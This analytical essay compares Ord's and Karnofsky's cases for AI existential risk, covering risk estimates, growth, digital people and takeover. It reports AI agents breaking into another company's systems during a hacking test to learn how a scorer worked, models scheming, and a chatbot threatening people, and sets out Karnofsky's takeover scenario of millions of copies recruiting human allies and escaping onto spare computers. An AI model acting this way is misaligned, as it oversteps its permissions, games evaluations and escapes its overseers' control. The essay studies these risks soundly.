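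The rest of the argument depends very little on this passage about surviving a takeover. Nautilus' *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020), an abridged version of the chapter, keeps the steps from flawed values to a struggle for control but leaves the passage out. It also drops a later line about whether humanity will come through the development of AI with its "longterm potential intact". A reader can follow the magazine's version and become worried about AI without learning that Ord counts outcomes other than extinction as existential catastrophes.

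Humanity's potential also gives Ord a reason to want AI, which could protect us from other existential risks and might make the long-term future better than anything we could achieve without it. He therefore argues for "due caution" and against abandoning the technology. Someone who expects a vast future has more to gain from AI as well as more to lose.

### What AI researchers thought

Ord admits that the argument about AI is the most speculative case for a major risk in his book. He thinks a speculative case for a large risk can still matter more than a solid case for a tiny one, such as asteroids. To judge how speculative the AI argument is, he looks at what people in the field believe. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni had called the worry "very much a fringe argument". Ord counters with warnings from Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's most popular textbook, and Shane Legg, the chief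 scientist of DeepMind.

His main evidence is a 2016 survey of more than 300 top researchers in machine learning. On average, they gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform human workers at every task, and at a lower cost, by 2061, and a 10% chance that it would do so by 2025. Ord reports that 70% agreed with Russell's broad argument about why advanced AI might be dangerous, and that 48% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, while only 12% wanted a lower one. Half of the researchers put the chance that the long-term impact of artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" at 5% or more. Ord asks in how many other fields the typical leading researcher would give a one in twenty chance that achieving the field's ultimate goal would be extremely bad for humanity.

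These survey results are a good answer to Etzioni, since a danger that half the field takes this seriously is not a fringe concern. They are much weaker as a forecast, because people who are good at building AI may not be good at predicting it, and Ord himself treats the dates as a measure of what experts find plausible. Respondents also weren't asked what would cause the extremely bad outcomes, so some may have been thinking of war or deliberate misuse.

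Katja Grace, the survey's lead author, and her colleagues repeated it in 2022 and 2023. Ord notes in *Broad Timelines* (2026) that the researchers' expected wait for machines that can do every task shortened by about 30% between those two surveys. In 2023 they put the chance of such machines by 2047 at 50%. That was more than a decade earlier than the 2016 forecast, but their median probability of an extremely bad outcome was still 5%.

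### One in ten

Ord puts the existential risk from unaligned AI over the next hundred years at 1 in 10. He puts engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, and nuclear war and climate change at 1 in 1,000 each. AI therefore accounts for more than half of his total of about 1 in 6.

He explained the number to Wiblin and colleagues as the product of two others. He put the chance that we create something more intelligent than humanity this century at about 50%, and the chance that, if we do, we come through the transition in charge of our future at 80%. The remaining 20%, multiplied by 50%, gives 10%.

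The 50% roughly matches what researchers said, but the 20% is much more of a personal judgment. Ord contrasts two ways of estimating the chance of something that has never happened. One is to start with a tiny probability and raise it only when hard evidence comes in. The other, which he prefers, is to start with an overall impression and adjust it. If machines came to outperform us at everything, he writes, we shouldn't be shocked if they inherited our future. The two methods give similar answers when there is plenty of evidence, but here there isn't, so the starting point matters a great deal.

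Ord compares this to a disagreement between the physicists Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi when they first discussed the possibility of an atomic bomb. Fermi thought the conservative thing was to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought it was to assume the bomb would happen and take precautions. Szilard was right about the bomb, but the example favors Szilard's method because people rarely remember speculative dangers that came to nothing.

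The survey suggests that Ord was more worried than most researchers. Their median of 5% was also conditional on somebody building AGI, so his 20% is four times as high. If he had used their 5%, his calculation would have given 2.5%, or 1 in 40. Part of the gap may be a difference in what they were estimating. Ord counts worlds in which people survive but never regain control, and a researcher prompted with the words "human extinction" might not.

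Ord's estimate is of the chance that unaligned AI causes us to lose our potential, though the list of topics for the 2020 interview describes it as the chance that unaligned AI causes human extinction. It is also not quite the same as the chance of an AI takeover, because Ord says that a takeover could turn out well if we are lucky. His multiplication doesn't account for that possibility. If a quarter of takeovers turned out well, a 10% chance of takeover would mean a 7.5% chance of catastrophe.

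Ord never meant the number to be precise enough for that to matter. In 2024 he said that he had usually rounded his estimates to the nearest factor of ten. Taken literally, this means 1 in 10 could stand for anything between about 3% and 30%. The estimate is precise enough to show that Ord thinks AI is far more dangerous than asteroids, but not to show whether a project that lowers the risk by a tenth of a percentage point has made a difference.

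### What changed after 2020

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord reviewed how the risks had changed since he wrote the book. On AI, the biggest technical change was the shift from systems like AlphaZero to language models such as ChatGPT, which learn by predicting text. AlphaZero was an agent, trained to beat an opponent whatever the opponent did. A language model isn't inherently an agent, so Ord said the scenario he had focused on in the book "doesn't directly apply". He expected people to build powerful agents out of language models, but they might not have to. Perhaps developers could use non-agent AGI to help make agents safe, or governments could ban advanced agents and still benefit from non-agent systems.

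Language models also changed his argument about values. AlphaZero had no information about human values, and it was unclear how anyone could teach it. A language model is trained on around a trillion words, including a great deal of fiction in which people act and judge each other's actions. Ord remarked that such a model has probably read more academic ethics than he has. He said these systems already had plenty of information about ethics, and the difficulty now was to make them care. This greatly weakens his 2020 claim that we can't get our values into a machine's training. It doesn't affect his reply to the skeptics' joke, in which he said that a machine could understand what we want and still not want it.

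He had also become less sure that AI would rapidly surpass human abilities. Language models improve quickly towards the human level because they learn from text written by humans, and he thought they might then plateau or improve more slowly unless developers found a new approach.

Other changes were for the worse. AI companies that had been relatively cautious had come to depend on the computing power of corporate partners, and in 2023 the race between them became a race between the largest companies on Earth. Microsoft released a chatbot that threatened revenge on a journalist and threatened to kill an AI ethics researcher. Ord thought it was simulating a vengeful character rather than seeking vengeance itself, but he still called it "badly misaligned". He feared that competition would push companies to release systems too soon and make it harder for them to stop. He counted governments'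 new interest as good news, including a declaration on AI safety that 28 countries and the European Union had signed. He called the overall picture mixed and gave no new estimate of the risk. He replied "I'm not sure" when 80,000 Hours asked him in 2025 whether it was above or below 1 in 10.

In that interview he said that AI had turned out to imitate human reasoning and not to be an agent by default, which he called a gift. Nobody had planned this for safety. He also discussed a shift towards giving models more computing power to answer each question. If developers rely on this extra computing to reach a given level of ability, a system that might have cost a dollar an hour to run could cost $10,000 an hour. An early superhuman machine could then be far too expensive to run in the millions of copies Ord had imagined in 2020, at least until costs fell.

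Developers, meanwhile, have returned to reinforcement learning. They use it to train language models on tasks such as mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the result, and to make them better at acting on their own. In the podcast episode *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025), according to its summary, Ord discussed how this training has led language models to pursue goals and sometimes to scheme. According to an August report by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 during a test of their hacking ability, apparently to learn how the test's scorer worked.

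The agents crossed a boundary, apparently to get something that would help their score, which is a small version of the behavior Ord predicted from reward-seeking machines. This isn't evidence that they wanted to rule the world or to survive. In 2020 Ord could write that no existing AI system could carry out any stage of his takeover story. After July 2026, that is harder to say about the early stages. The later stages, in which a machine turns a foothold into power over the world, are still as speculative as they were.

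Expectations about timing have changed too. In 2020 Ord wrote that even people who urged caution agreed that AGI was "decades, not years" away, and that the real disagreement was over whether such a distant danger should concern us now. By March 2026, according to Ord's *Broad Timelines*, people with short timelines were talking about the next five years, and many with long timelines about the next 10 to 20. Ord's own median date was 2038 for AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that was doubling the pace of scientific and technological progress. He was very uncertain, with an 80% range from three years to a hundred. If such AI arrives in 2038, most people alive today will still be alive then, so the danger matters more to those who give moral weight only to present people.

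These dates are also hard to reconcile with Ord's 1 in 10 estimate. An 80% range that ends a hundred years from now implies about a 90% chance that the machine arrives within the century. In 2020, Ord put the chance of a machine more intelligent than humanity at 50%. If he still thought there was a 20% chance of losing our potential once it arrived, the risk would now be about 18%. Either he has become more optimistic about keeping such machines under control, or the original estimate was too rough to reflect the change.

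He has since changed his argument in one way that probably implies a lower chance of a sudden takeover. In July 2026 he compared a newly trained superintelligence to a brilliant graduate who still has to apply for entry-level jobs. However intelligent it was, it might lack the experience and relationships that senior roles require, and he thought acquiring them could take from six months to 20 years, depending on the job. His argument in the book moved more quickly from intelligence to power.

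Ord's advice has changed more than his estimate. In 2020 he noted that people worried about AI usually recommended research on alignment rather than regulation. He also told the Future of Life Institute that humanity would find it extremely difficult to slow technological progress. He didn't recommend trying, because the few people who cared about the long-term future would only annoy those they wanted to convince. By July 2026 he favored a moratorium on superintelligence and thought the United States and China could eventually agree to one. He argued, among other things, that nobody had shown superintelligence to be safe and that Silicon Valley had no right to impose such a risk on everyone else before most of the world had seriously considered it. People alive today can make that second objection on their own behalf.

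## The Most Important Century in 2021: digital people and a galaxy-wide civilization

Karnofsky, like Ord, came to AI from global health. After GiveWell, he co-founded Open Philanthropy, which makes riskier grants. In the summer of 2021 he began a series of posts on his blog, Cold Takes, arguing that this could be the most important century in human history because of AI. In *The "most important century" blog post series*, he admits that the idea has "a wacky, sci-fi feel" and is very far from where he expected to end up. In the early posts he writes little about AI itself and describes where technology could eventually take civilization, so that readers can see what they might get much sooner if AI sped up research.

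### An empty galaxy

Karnofsky starts *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild* by observing that humanity will probably be able to spread through the galaxy eventually, and that nobody else seems to have done so. If both claims are right, we live at the very beginning of the period in which the galaxy goes from nearly lifeless to largely populated, and we are among the first of an enormous number of people who will ever live. He calculates that settlers travelling at the speed of a fast existing spacecraft would reach the edge of the Milky Way in about 1.4 billion years, and he thinks the real time would be far shorter.

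Karnofsky knows that this sounds like a delusion of grandeur, and he was skeptical for years for that reason. But he argues that the alternatives are strange too. If our descendants settle the galaxy in 500 years, or even in 100,000 years after many civilizations have risen and fallen, that date is still less than a pixel away from this century on a chart of the galaxy's whole history. The delay matters a great deal to someone deciding what to do with her life, however, because 100,000 years is a thousand centuries and she lives in only one. Karnofsky concedes that the slower view is less urgent for our generation.

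Humanity might never settle the galaxy. It might be technically impossible, people might not want to go, or their settlements might not last. We might also destroy ourselves first. If we did so by building AI with its own goals, that AI could settle the galaxy in our place, so how we handled AI would still have shaped everything that followed. Aliens might settle the galaxy before us, though they have had almost 14 billion years and have not done so yet. They might already be here and hiding, but then they are leaving an enormous amount of energy uncollected around the stars we can see.

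Karnofsky gives these possibilities a combined probability of more than 50%, so he doesn't expect our descendants to fill the galaxy, but he doesn't rule it out. Here "wild" can describe either an idea or someone's certainty about it. Hidden aliens are a wild idea. A civilization that prefers to stay at home is an ordinary one, but it would be wild to be certain that nobody will want to leave at any time in the next 100,000 years.

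The Fermi paradox is the puzzle of why the galaxy appears empty when it has so many stars where life could have begun. Karnofsky favors the explanation that intelligent life is extremely rare, which would mean that we have already taken the hardest steps towards a galactic civilization. Signs of intelligent life elsewhere in the galaxy would count heavily against his view, because he would then suspect that whatever had stopped those beings from spreading would stop us too. Ord treats the possibility that we are alone as a reason to value humanity, while Karnofsky treats it as evidence about where we stand in history.

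### What copying people would do to the economy

An unusual era could still last a hundred thousand years. In *The Duplicator*, Karnofsky uses a machine from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* to show how the distant future might arrive quickly. A person walks in, and two identical adults walk out with the same memories and skills. Copies of a great biologist could pursue every experiment the original has no time for, and some could retrain as physicists.

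The larger effect comes from a feedback loop. People have ideas, ideas raise output, and higher output can support more people, who have more ideas. Karnofsky thinks this loop made the economy grow faster and faster for most of history. It broke a couple of centuries ago, when richer families began having fewer children, and growth has been roughly steady since then. The Duplicator would restore the loop, because a society could turn wealth into more workers without anyone having to raise a child.

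Karnofsky gives a small model in a footnote. In the first year, 100 people produce 100 units of goods. Every 10 units pay for one new copy, and the 100 people have five ideas, which raise productivity by 5%. If the number of ideas then rises in proportion to the number of people, the economy grows like this:

| Year | People | Output per person | Total output | Total output without copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
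| 1 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 | 170 | 1.35 | 229 | 128 |
| 11 | 363 | 2.31 | 839 | 163 |
| 16 | 1,728 | 9.14 | 15,792 | 208 |

Without copying, the economy doubles about every 14 years, but with copying it slightly more than doubles in the first five years and grows almost nineteenfold in the last five. If the calculation is continued for long enough, the size of the economy goes to infinity, which is impossible. Karnofsky expects growth to stop at some physical limit, such as the supply of energy or atoms, but he thinks the world economy could be doubling every year or even every month before then.

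The model leaves out the possibility that good ideas get harder to find. Karnofsky acknowledges that growth accelerates only if the population increases faster than the difficulty of finding the next idea. He also notes an open debate about whether the economic record shows one long acceleration or several eras, each faster than the one before. If it shows several eras, the past is weaker evidence that more minds would be enough to start another acceleration.

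### Digital people

Nobody can build a Duplicator, but software is easy to copy. In Cold Takes' *Digital People FAQ*, Karnofsky asks readers to imagine a computer simulation of a particular person that responds to everything in its virtual world as the real person would. His example is the football player Jerry Rice, who appeared as a crude figure in a 1997 video game. If the designers kept improving it until it joked with its virtual children and filed its virtual taxes just as Rice would, the figure would be a digital person. The term also covers beings that weren't copied from a human brain, if they have moral standing and are at least as capable as we are.

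Digital people don't exist, and neuroscientists are nowhere near understanding the brain well enough to copy one. Karnofsky thinks the knowledge is harder to get than the hardware. According to an estimate he cites, a computer that cost about $10,000 in 2021 could do a tenth of the computation needed to match a brain's behavior. But the estimate's high-end figure is ten million times its best guess, so hardware might be a serious obstacle. He expects digital people within decades only if AI first speeds up science.

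He also believes that accurate simulations of people would be conscious. In one thought experiment, surgeons replace your neurons one at a time with electronic parts that send the same signals. Your behavior would never change, so you could never remark that your experience was fading. Karnofsky thinks you would end up with a fully electronic brain and be as conscious as before. A critic can reply that your experience might fade while you kept reporting it, because the new parts would produce the same words either way. If the critic is right, Karnofsky thinks the stakes would be lower but still high. Unconscious copies could still do the work, settle the galaxy, and decide how biological humans lived.

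Karnofsky's *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* begins with productivity. Unlike the Duplicator's copies, digital people could run at different speeds. Suppose a company has enough computing power to run 1,000 copies of a scientist at normal speed. In a year they do 1,000 years of work. If running a mind 100 times faster takes 100 times as much computing power, the company could instead run ten copies at 100 times the normal speed. They would also do 1,000 years of work, but each would experience a century in that year. A problem that takes one person ten years of thought would take about five weeks. Experiments on cells and telescope observations would not go any faster, so the gain would be largest in work such as mathematics and software.

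Copying could also improve the study of human behavior. A woman wondering whether to take up meditation could have a copy try it for several years and report back. Because the two started out identical, comparing them would isolate the effect of meditation much better than today's comparisons between people who meditate and people who don't.

Whoever controlled a virtual world would control everything its inhabitants experienced. Digital people would never have to get cancer or go hungry, and the software could prevent them from hitting each other. But if the law allowed server owners to run anything on their servers, they could copy people and torture them or force them to work. Karnofsky therefore thinks a decent digital society would need to protect basic rights from the start.

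Space would also be much easier for digital people to settle. They could live anywhere a computer could run, and the galaxy has plenty of metal and energy. Ord's settlers, by contrast, would have to keep human bodies alive between the stars, or at least find somewhere for them to live on arrival. Karnofsky refers readers to Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* for estimates of how large the population might become, though he calls them extremely speculative.

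The last consequence Karnofsky describes is that a society could lock in its values and last almost unchanged for billions of years. Its leaders need not age or die. A dictator could reprogram the virtual world to return to an earlier state whenever he was about to lose power or an unwelcome religion began to spread. Outsiders could still destroy the server, but it might be light-years from anybody who wanted to. The same methods could permanently protect human rights or prevent any dictator from taking over.

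This is the least developed part of the argument. A reset can stop a population from rebelling, but it does nothing about a rival fleet or a flaw in the reset program, and a billion years is a long time to go without either. In the series' roadmap, Cold Takes' *The Most Important Century*, Karnofsky lists lock-in as a weak point and says he could have done more to explain how AI would lead to it. (MacAskill later gave lock-in a much larger place in his own case.)

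### What "most important century" means

Karnofsky gives the title of his series two meanings in the Cold Takes post *Some additional detail on what I mean by "most important century"*. The first is that "humans as we know them" will stop being the main force in world events during this century, so we now have our best chance to influence what comes next. Digital people or AI systems with their own goals might take over that role. The second, larger meaning is that whoever or whatever is then in charge will create stable civilizations with fixed values, which will fill the galaxy for billions of years. If enough of that is settled by 2100, this would be the most important century for all intelligent life in the galaxy.

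He roughly estimates that the first claim has at least a 50% chance of being true, and the second at least 25%, if somebody develops AI this century that can automate scientific research. He puts the chance of such AI by 2100 at about two-thirds, which gives roughly 33% and 17% overall. Elsewhere he gives a rounder range of 15–30% to cover both claims.

The phrase is less exact than these numbers suggest. Karnofsky says he chose it largely as a "wake-up call", and that the series would still be right in an important way if something even more remarkable happened five billion years from now. He also writes in the roadmap that it is "very unclear whether this would be a good or bad thing". He thinks even successful expansion might be bad, particularly if it prevented other forms of life from emerging.

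Ord starts with a wonderful future and asks what could take it away. In a 2019 talk, he said that humanity had gained the power to destroy itself and "all our potential, forever". Karnofsky instead starts with a decision whose results might be vast and permanent, and leaves open whether they will be wonderful. If people built a happy galactic civilization this century, Ord would say they had avoided a catastrophe, while Karnofsky would say they had lived through the most important century ever.

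This spares Karnofsky some of Ord's difficulties, because he doesn't have to define humanity's potential or say how much of it a contented but Earthbound people would have lost. But knowing how much depends on a decision isn't enough to know which way to influence it. Karnofsky accepts this, and ends his series with a "call to vigilance" instead of a call to action, because many possible actions could make matters worse.

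His first meaning doesn't depend on settling space, and it could matter even to someone who cares only about people now alive. He expects digital people to become the dominant political and military power soon after they appear, simply because they would be so numerous and fast. If that happened in the 2060s, many people alive today would spend their old age under a government of digital people. They might get a cure for aging if relations were good, but they would have little recourse if relations were bad.

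The second meaning depends on the cosmic future, and a person-affecting view removes a large part of it. On such a view, nobody loses anything if a trillion happy digital people never come to exist. But many who hold such a view think it is bad to create people whose lives are miserable, so they could still object to a galaxy full of enslaved copies. Bostrom pointed out long ago that some living people might also survive to enjoy the settled universe. If a simulation of your brain would be you, which Karnofsky thinks is "sort of" true, you might spend a million years in one of these societies.

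### Is this the most influential time?

MacAskill had argued against claims of this kind before the series appeared. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) takes the phrase "hinge of history" from Parfit, who used it for our own time. He defines a time as influential to the extent that someone can do good by spending a unit of resources then rather than investing it. He asks whether altruists should give their money away now or save it for their successors. At a return of 5% a year, a fund grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, and waiting that long would barely shorten a future of billions of years. A longtermist should therefore apparently save, unless our opportunities are unusually good.

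His first argument starts from a calculation that a trillion trillion people could be still to come if humanity settles even a thousandth of the Milky Way's stars. Before you look at any evidence, your chance of being among the million most influential of them is one in a million trillion, about the chance of being dealt three royal flushes in a row. With only a hundred trillion people to come, the chance is one in a hundred million. To raise that second figure to 10%, you would need evidence that favored the claim by a factor of about ten million. The arguments about AI and extinction don't come from trials, and even a well-run medical trial that just reaches the usual standard of significance provides a factor of about three.

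MacAskill also finds the claim that we live at the most influential moment ever "fishy". If a supposedly shuffled pack of cards comes out in perfect order, you should suspect that it wasn't shuffled. Likewise, if you conclude that you live at the most influential moment ever, you should suspect your reasoning. People have made this mistake before. More than two thousand years ago, the Chinese statesman Li Si urged his ruler to unify the country at once because such a moment came only once in 10,000 ages.

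Karnofsky, in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, says that this argument is close to his own biggest past doubt. He replies that we already know we are not a random sample of everyone who will ever live. If civilization has billions of years ahead of it, we are among the very earliest people, and the earliest people are much more likely to be around when it first spreads. Suppose there is a 10% chance that our descendants launch a galactic civilization in the next 10,000 years. Spread evenly over 100 centuries, that is a 1 in 1,000 chance per century. To reach his 15–30%, Karnofsky would still need evidence that raises the odds by a factor of a hundred or more, but that is far less than a factor of ten million. He hopes to supply it by pointing out how fast the economy has grown in the last two centuries and how recently anyone began trying to build AI.

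MacAskill concedes much of this. He agrees that living on a single planet makes our time unusual, and that growth can't continue at its present rate. At 2% a year, after 10,000 years each atom in the galaxy would have to support 10¹⁹ times the output of today's world economy. He accepts that the most influential people may well live within the next few thousand years. If there is an even chance that they live in the next 3,000 years, the average century in that period has a chance of almost 2%, which is closer to Karnofsky's figure than to one in a hundred million. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about whether the most influential century is this one.

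MacAskill also argues that we should pass our money on to our successors, who will probably know far more than we do. An educated European in 1600 believed in werewolves, accepted slavery, and had no idea how long the future might be. She would have done better to pass her money on to us than to spend it on what seemed important to her. This is a good argument unless somebody permanently settles the important questions before the wiser people arrive, as Karnofsky thinks could happen.

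Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects to how MacAskill sets up the first argument. MacAskill's version of the claim assumes that humanity survives and reaches the stars, but Parfit called this time decisive because we might *not* survive it. If there is a 10% chance that the 7.7 billion people now alive are the last, then there is a 10% chance that the million most influential people are drawn from only 7.7 billion. That gives you at least a one in 77,000 chance of being among them, about thirteen orders of magnitude above MacAskill's lowest figure. Mogensen adds that MacAskill never makes clear what counts as investing. If it means spending now for the sake of the distant future, then reducing the risk of extinction is itself an investment, and the advice to save no longer conflicts with it.

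The advice to save also doesn't apply to someone who cares only about people alive now, since they will all be dead in 200 years. She can want protection from a dangerous machine without believing that hers is the most influential century in history.

MacAskill has since moved much closer to Karnofsky's view. 80,000 Hours titled one part of its 2025 interview with him "Will was wrong(ish) on AI timelines and hinge of history". He now thinks that humanity is entering one of its most critical periods, and that decisions made within a few years could affect the world for millions of years.

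## The Most Important Century in 2021 and 2022: automated science and AI that could overpower humanity

Karnofsky's claim about this century depends on the distant future arriving quickly. He thinks it could, because AI might take over the work of inventing things, and most of the later posts in his series are about that possibility. Before he gets to AI, he tries to show that the economy can't keep growing by a few percent a year indefinitely, as most people expect it to.

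### Growth that has to end

In *This Can't Go On*, a post on Cold Takes, Karnofsky compares two charts of the world economy. One starts in 1950 and shows steady growth. The other starts in 5000 BC, and its line stays almost flat for thousands of years before turning nearly vertical at the end. Everyone alive today has lived only in the vertical part, so such fast growth feels normal.

He then calculates, much as MacAskill does, how long this can go on. At 2% a year, an economy doubles about every 35 years, and after 8,200 years it would be 3×10⁷⁰ times its present size. The Milky Way probably has fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, and nobody could get beyond it in that time without travelling faster than light. Each atom would therefore have to support several economies the size of today's world economy. This isn't strictly impossible, since economic output measures value rather than matter. Karnofsky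 grants that it is imaginable, but thinks it would require a far more radical change in how people live than any in history.

The galaxy is only a generous upper limit in this argument, which is stronger if people never leave the Earth. In that case, since the Earth has roughly 10⁵⁰ atoms, the economy would reach one present-day world economy per atom in about 5,800 years.

If growth can't continue at this rate, it could slow to a stop, speed up until it hits a physical limit, or end in a global catastrophe. Even explosive growth would be brief, because an economy that doubled every year would run out of atoms within about 250 years, and one that doubled every month within 20. Whichever happens, ours is probably one of the 80 or so fastest-growing centuries there will ever be.

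But growth could also continue at 2% for another few thousand years and then gradually fade, and nobody alive today would notice the difference. Karnofsky argues that an explosion is a serious possibility by citing an analysis by David Roodman, his colleague at Open Philanthropy, who fitted a curve to the whole history of economic growth. If the curve continues, output becomes infinite this century. However, growth has been fairly steady for the last few generations, so something would have to make it accelerate again. The growth argument is more useful for answering an objection than for making predictions. People can't dismiss a strange future on the grounds that the economy has always grown by a few percent a year, because it didn't grow that way for most of history.

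### AI that does the science

Karnofsky thinks AI could restart the acceleration. He uses the name PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement) for AI that can do essentially everything people now do to advance science and technology. PASTA would be one form of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. It could be one system or many, and it wouldn't need skills unrelated to science and technology, such as childcare.

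To show how developers might build it, he imagines training a system like AlphaZero on a game called "Cause scientific and technological advancement". The system's moves would include downloading papers and designing experiments, and a panel of human judges would score it on how much it sped up science. He calls this wildly impractical and expects developers instead to train separate systems for separate jobs, such as writing papers or designing factories, and others to check the results and manage the work. Each system might make money on its own, until together they could do everything in science that used to require a person.

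At that point, the feedback loop Karnofsky described with his copying machine would begin, without anyone having to copy a human mind. The extra output would pay for computers to run more AI researchers. Computers already help with research, but they haven't started the loop because people still have to do part of the work and the number of people grows slowly.

The word "everything" matters because the work AI can't do limits how much it can speed up research. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI can do half of the work. If the AI does its half ten times faster than people would, the project takes 55 days. Even an infinitely fast AI couldn't get it below 50, because people would still need that long for their half. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. Karnofsky lists full automation as one of the weak points of his series, and says he could have done more to explain how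 complete the automation has to be.

PASTA might also have goals that nobody intended. Developers train a system by rewarding results, and they can't tell what its goals are by looking at the millions of numbers inside it. Karnofsky imagines a system that is rewarded for making money and advancing technology, and that often gains control of more electric power when it does these things. It might start to seek electric power for its own sake, and its developers might not notice until it was quite powerful. Similarly, evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but many people care more about status or enjoyment. In a guest post for the series, Ajeya Cotra, another colleague at Open Philanthropy, compares training a model to hiring an employee who does good work for reasons the employer can't see. The concern applies to any system whose goals differ from what its developers had in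 mind, not only to one that wants reward, like Ord's Lego robot.

### When it might arrive

In 2021 Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060, and about two-thirds by 2100. His main source was a report by Cotra that uses "biological anchors", estimates of how much computation brains perform.

Cotra starts with the amount of computation in a human brain, then estimates how much more a developer would need to train a model of that size, since training means running the model an enormous number of times. Cotra then projects hardware prices and research budgets to estimate when somebody could afford it. Nobody knows how much training a scientist's mind would take, so Cotra uses several estimates. The highest is the total computation that all animal brains have performed over the course of evolution. Karnofsky wrote in 2021 that no AI model had been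 even 1% as large as a human brain, measured by computation, but that models of that size would become affordable relatively soon. He thought developers might be able to afford even the evolutionary total by the end of the century.

The obvious weakness of this method is that a developer might have enough computers and still not know how to use them to train an AI scientist. But if the amount of computation that produced human intelligence by blind trial and error becomes affordable this century, it is hard to be confident that AI of this kind is more than a century away. Karnofsky says the method bounds the date but doesn't pinpoint it. He notes that its results agree with a survey of AI researchers, but also that AI forecasting is not an established field and has no expert consensus like the one on climate change.

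### Winning by numbers

In the 2021 series, Karnofsky says little about how AI systems could defeat us. He took up that question in June 2022 in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes. By "defeat" he means that everyone could be "killed, enslaved or forcibly contained". He sets aside why AI systems would want this and asks only whether they would succeed if they tried.

Earlier writers such as Bostrom had answered by imagining a superintelligence that could outplan everyone and invent weapons beyond our understanding. Karnofsky takes this seriously but doesn't think the danger depends on it. Even if AI systems were no more capable than skilled people, there could be enough of them to overpower humanity.

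His arithmetic relies on the fact that training a model takes far more computation than running it. Using figures from Cotra's report, he supposes that someone develops the first human-level system around 2036. It can do any job that a person could do remotely on a computer. Training it takes 10³⁰ operations, and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. Once training is over, the same amount of computation could run copies for a total of

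10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years.

So if training took a year, the developer could use the same hardware to run about 300 million copies for the next year. That is more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies might have the skills of highly paid engineers and traders. They could earn money to rent more computers and find cheaper ways to run themselves, so their numbers could soon reach the billions.

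The number of copies depends heavily on how much computation it takes to train the system compared with running it. Karnofsky assumes that running each copy takes a tenth of the computation in the report's central estimate. With the central estimate and the same amount of training computation, there would be only 30 million copies. (He says that using the central estimates throughout would make his point stronger, but would also mean that the system arrived later.) The extra computation that developers now give models for each answer could reduce the number much further, and Ord thought it could make early superhuman machines expensive. If each copy needed a thousand times as much computation as Karnofsky assumed, there would be 300,000 copies instead of 300 million. That would still be a larger workforce than Google's, but far smaller than the US armed forces. Computation keeps getting cheaper,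 though, so this would probably only delay the problem.

Karnofsky thinks a large population of AI systems would find a way to keep people from switching off their servers, for example by getting human allies to own property on their behalf. He asks us to imagine hundreds of millions of highly skilled people on another planet trying to bring down our civilization using only the internet. We would worry about them even though they couldn't set foot here. Keeping AI scarce might not make us safe either, because a single system that escaped into a world full of spare computers could copy itself with little competition. He admits all of this is speculative.

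One objection is that many companies and governments will have AI, so their systems will keep each other in check. Karnofsky replies that this won't help if the systems all have goals that differ from ours and are willing to work together against us. But that is far from certain. The world's soldiers could overthrow every government tomorrow if they all agreed to, and we don't worry about it because they have different loyalties. Copies of a single model are more likely to agree, since they start out identical, but they may not if they work for rival companies or countries. Karnofsky takes coordination as a premise, so his argument shows that defeat is possible without superintelligence, but not how likely it is.

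He thinks the possibility alone should make us nervous. Civilization has survived two world wars and thousands of years of natural disasters, and very few things could end it, even deliberately. If we are about to build something that could, he says, we should ask why it *wouldn't* be dangerous. It is reasonable to ask this of AI developers, although the argument doesn't establish how much to spend on the problem.

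### Which claims need the long future?

Karnofsky's likelihood claim, that AI could automate science and then defeat us, doesn't depend on anyone settling the galaxy or creating digital people with moral standing. AI doesn't have to be conscious to design a better chip or win a war. Karnofsky's post on PASTA mentions digital people as something PASTA might invent, and he mentions the galaxy as a place that AI with strange goals might fill with settlements devoted to science.

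His claim that a takeover would be bad mostly holds for people now alive as well. Being killed or enslaved is terrible for a person whether or not humanity had a billion years ahead of it. Containment is a less clear case. In July 2023, Karnofsky told Wiblin and Harris (2023), in *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*, that it was really unclear whether a takeover would kill everyone. Letting people have a nice life on Earth might take only a tiny share of the machines' resources, so they wouldn't need much of a reason to do it. In that case, people now alive would lose their freedom to run the world, and the machines would get everything beyond Earth.

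Whether space can be settled does affect this part of Karnofsky's argument. Machines spreading across billions of stars would give up very little by sparing the Earth. If settling space is impossible, the Earth is almost all they have, and they would give up much more by sparing it. A reader who doesn't believe in space settlement should therefore find his main reason for thinking we might survive a takeover less convincing. So even someone who cares only about people alive today has a reason to care whether space settlement is possible.

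Karnofsky brings in the long future when he explains his priorities. In the 2022 post, he writes that if the biggest problems with AI were unemployment or misinformation, he would probably still be helping people in poor countries. Predicting the future is hard, so he wants to work on speculative dangers only if they are enormous, "the ones that could matter for billions of years". But the defeat of humanity would also be the worst thing ever to happen to the people alive at the time. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people is 80 million expected deaths. Karnofsky could have justified his priorities by deaths on that scale, as long as the risk was high enough and he could help reduce it.

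The title of the series makes a different claim, that this century is the most important of all. To support it, Karnofsky has to compare this century with every century still to come, and he needs this one to settle what happens in them. If humanity stayed on Earth and lasted another thousand years, the arrival of PASTA in 2060 might be the biggest event since the invention of farming. But it would have at most ten more centuries to shape, and one of them could still matter more.

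### Does Karnofsky need longtermism?

Karnofsky has given both longtermist and more ordinary reasons for working on AI. When 80,000 Hours interviewed him about the series in 2021, he described going from buying bed nets against malaria to worrying about factory-farmed animals, and from there to future people and digital people. His longtermist argument was that if digital people will eventually exist, they make up most of the people we can help, and that the stakes for them are enormous.

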